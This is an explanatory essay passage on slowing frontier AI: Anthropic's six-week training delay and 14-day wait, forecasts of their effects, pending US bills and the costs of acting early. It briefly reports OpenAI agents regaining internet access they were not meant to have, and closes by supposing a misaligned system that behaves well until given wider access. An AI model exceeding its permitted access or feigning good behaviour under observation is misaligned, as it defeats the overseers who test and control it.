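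Anthropic's six-week postponement of one training run will probably delay dangerous capabilities only slightly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median estimate of two to three days by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. The forecasters suspect that their model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect can be much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues.

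The delay's value depends on more than those two or three days. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, the next model will be safer even if it arrives at almost the same time. A LessWrong reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't easily tell, but evaluators inside the company could, and they could also check what it did with the time.

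Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research into making later models more capable. The wait is meant to slow the process in which each AI helps build a better one. Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend it substantially.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
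| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones |

These are Lifland's medians, and they are highly uncertain. The estimates for the waiting periods assume that developers apply the wait to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that the delays are this short because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figures aren't independent support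 for it.

Repeated waits thus add up, unlike a single delay, but not to very much. In his first essay on the subject, Amodei hoped that pacing would gain "even an extra year or two". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver has to stop, and that Amodei is offering to slow to 85.

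Fourteen days is also short compared with the time people have needed to find and fix problems. OpenAI took 11 days in July to notice that its agents had regained internet access, and it still had no reliable fix in late September. Anthropic might find a similar fault in a new model just before the wait ended, with almost no time left to fix it. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, and it could at least show whether such a rule is workable before a law imposes a longer one.

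### The bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That requirement would address the danger that a product's first public failure kills thousands of people, but approval for release alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

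The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

A speed limit affects how much time there is to respond, but not how large each step is. In the model of jump size, the same yearly limit would allow either frequent small steps or a rare leap past the whole warning range. The government would need a second limit, on how much an AI model could improve between evaluations. It would also have to decide what to measure, because a general score might rise slowly while one dangerous skill improved quickly.

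Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every three and a half months, it will grow more than thirtyfold in that time. This delay is part of the response time, which is a strong reason to pass such a law before an accident creates demand for it.

Amodei agrees that the government should be able to block releases and internal training if the risk is unacceptable. Lifland supports that power but doesn't think it would be enough. He expects making superintelligence safe to take many years, and he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

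### What acting early costs

Some people will die because treatments arrive later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

A delay that isn't justified by preventing a mass-casualty accident may still be justified if it makes an irreversible catastrophe less likely. Suppose that slowing AI down postpones a treatment by six months, and that the treatment would save 100,000 lives a year. The delay would lead to 50,000 deaths. If it only prevented one accident that would have killed 10,000 people, it would lead to five times as many deaths as it prevented. But if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, it would save 80,000 lives on average. Nobody can measure such a small change in the chance of extinction, however,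 so a determined advocate could use this calculation to defend almost any delay.

A developer that slows down may also lose its lead to one that doesn't. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese developers is seldom longer than six to twelve months. He rejects a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that if things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic leads and only 60% when somebody else does, Anthropic would make the world less safe by stopping on its own. The same reasoning leads both sides to deploy in the race model, and every developer can apply it to itself.

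*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that employees of frontier AI companies published in July, describes this pressure on companies and countries. Its signatories, now 1,386, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Their request makes sense if a correction could take two years, because even a twelve-month lead over China would run out halfway through.

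Acting early can also keep people from learning things they could only learn by using AI. Laboratory tests might show that a medical AI gives good advice, for example, but a hospital would have to use it to find out that tired nurses stop checking that advice at night. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as people and organisations learn to work with it. They would rather make society better able to limit harm and recover from it than try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, which they think could make society more fragile.

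Banning the deployment of AI while research continues creates another danger. Sterri and Skjelbred warn that when the ban ended, people would suddenly face much more capable systems without having used the versions in between. Slow approval could have a milder form of the same effect. If a developer built a new system every three months but could get only every second one approved, each approved system would be two versions ahead of the last one the public had used.

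Regulators could reduce this problem by approving a new system for a few users first and adding more as evidence came in. A hundred hospitals might discover a dosing error before it reached ten thousand. They would be much less likely to discover that a system was misaligned if it behaved well until it had wider access.
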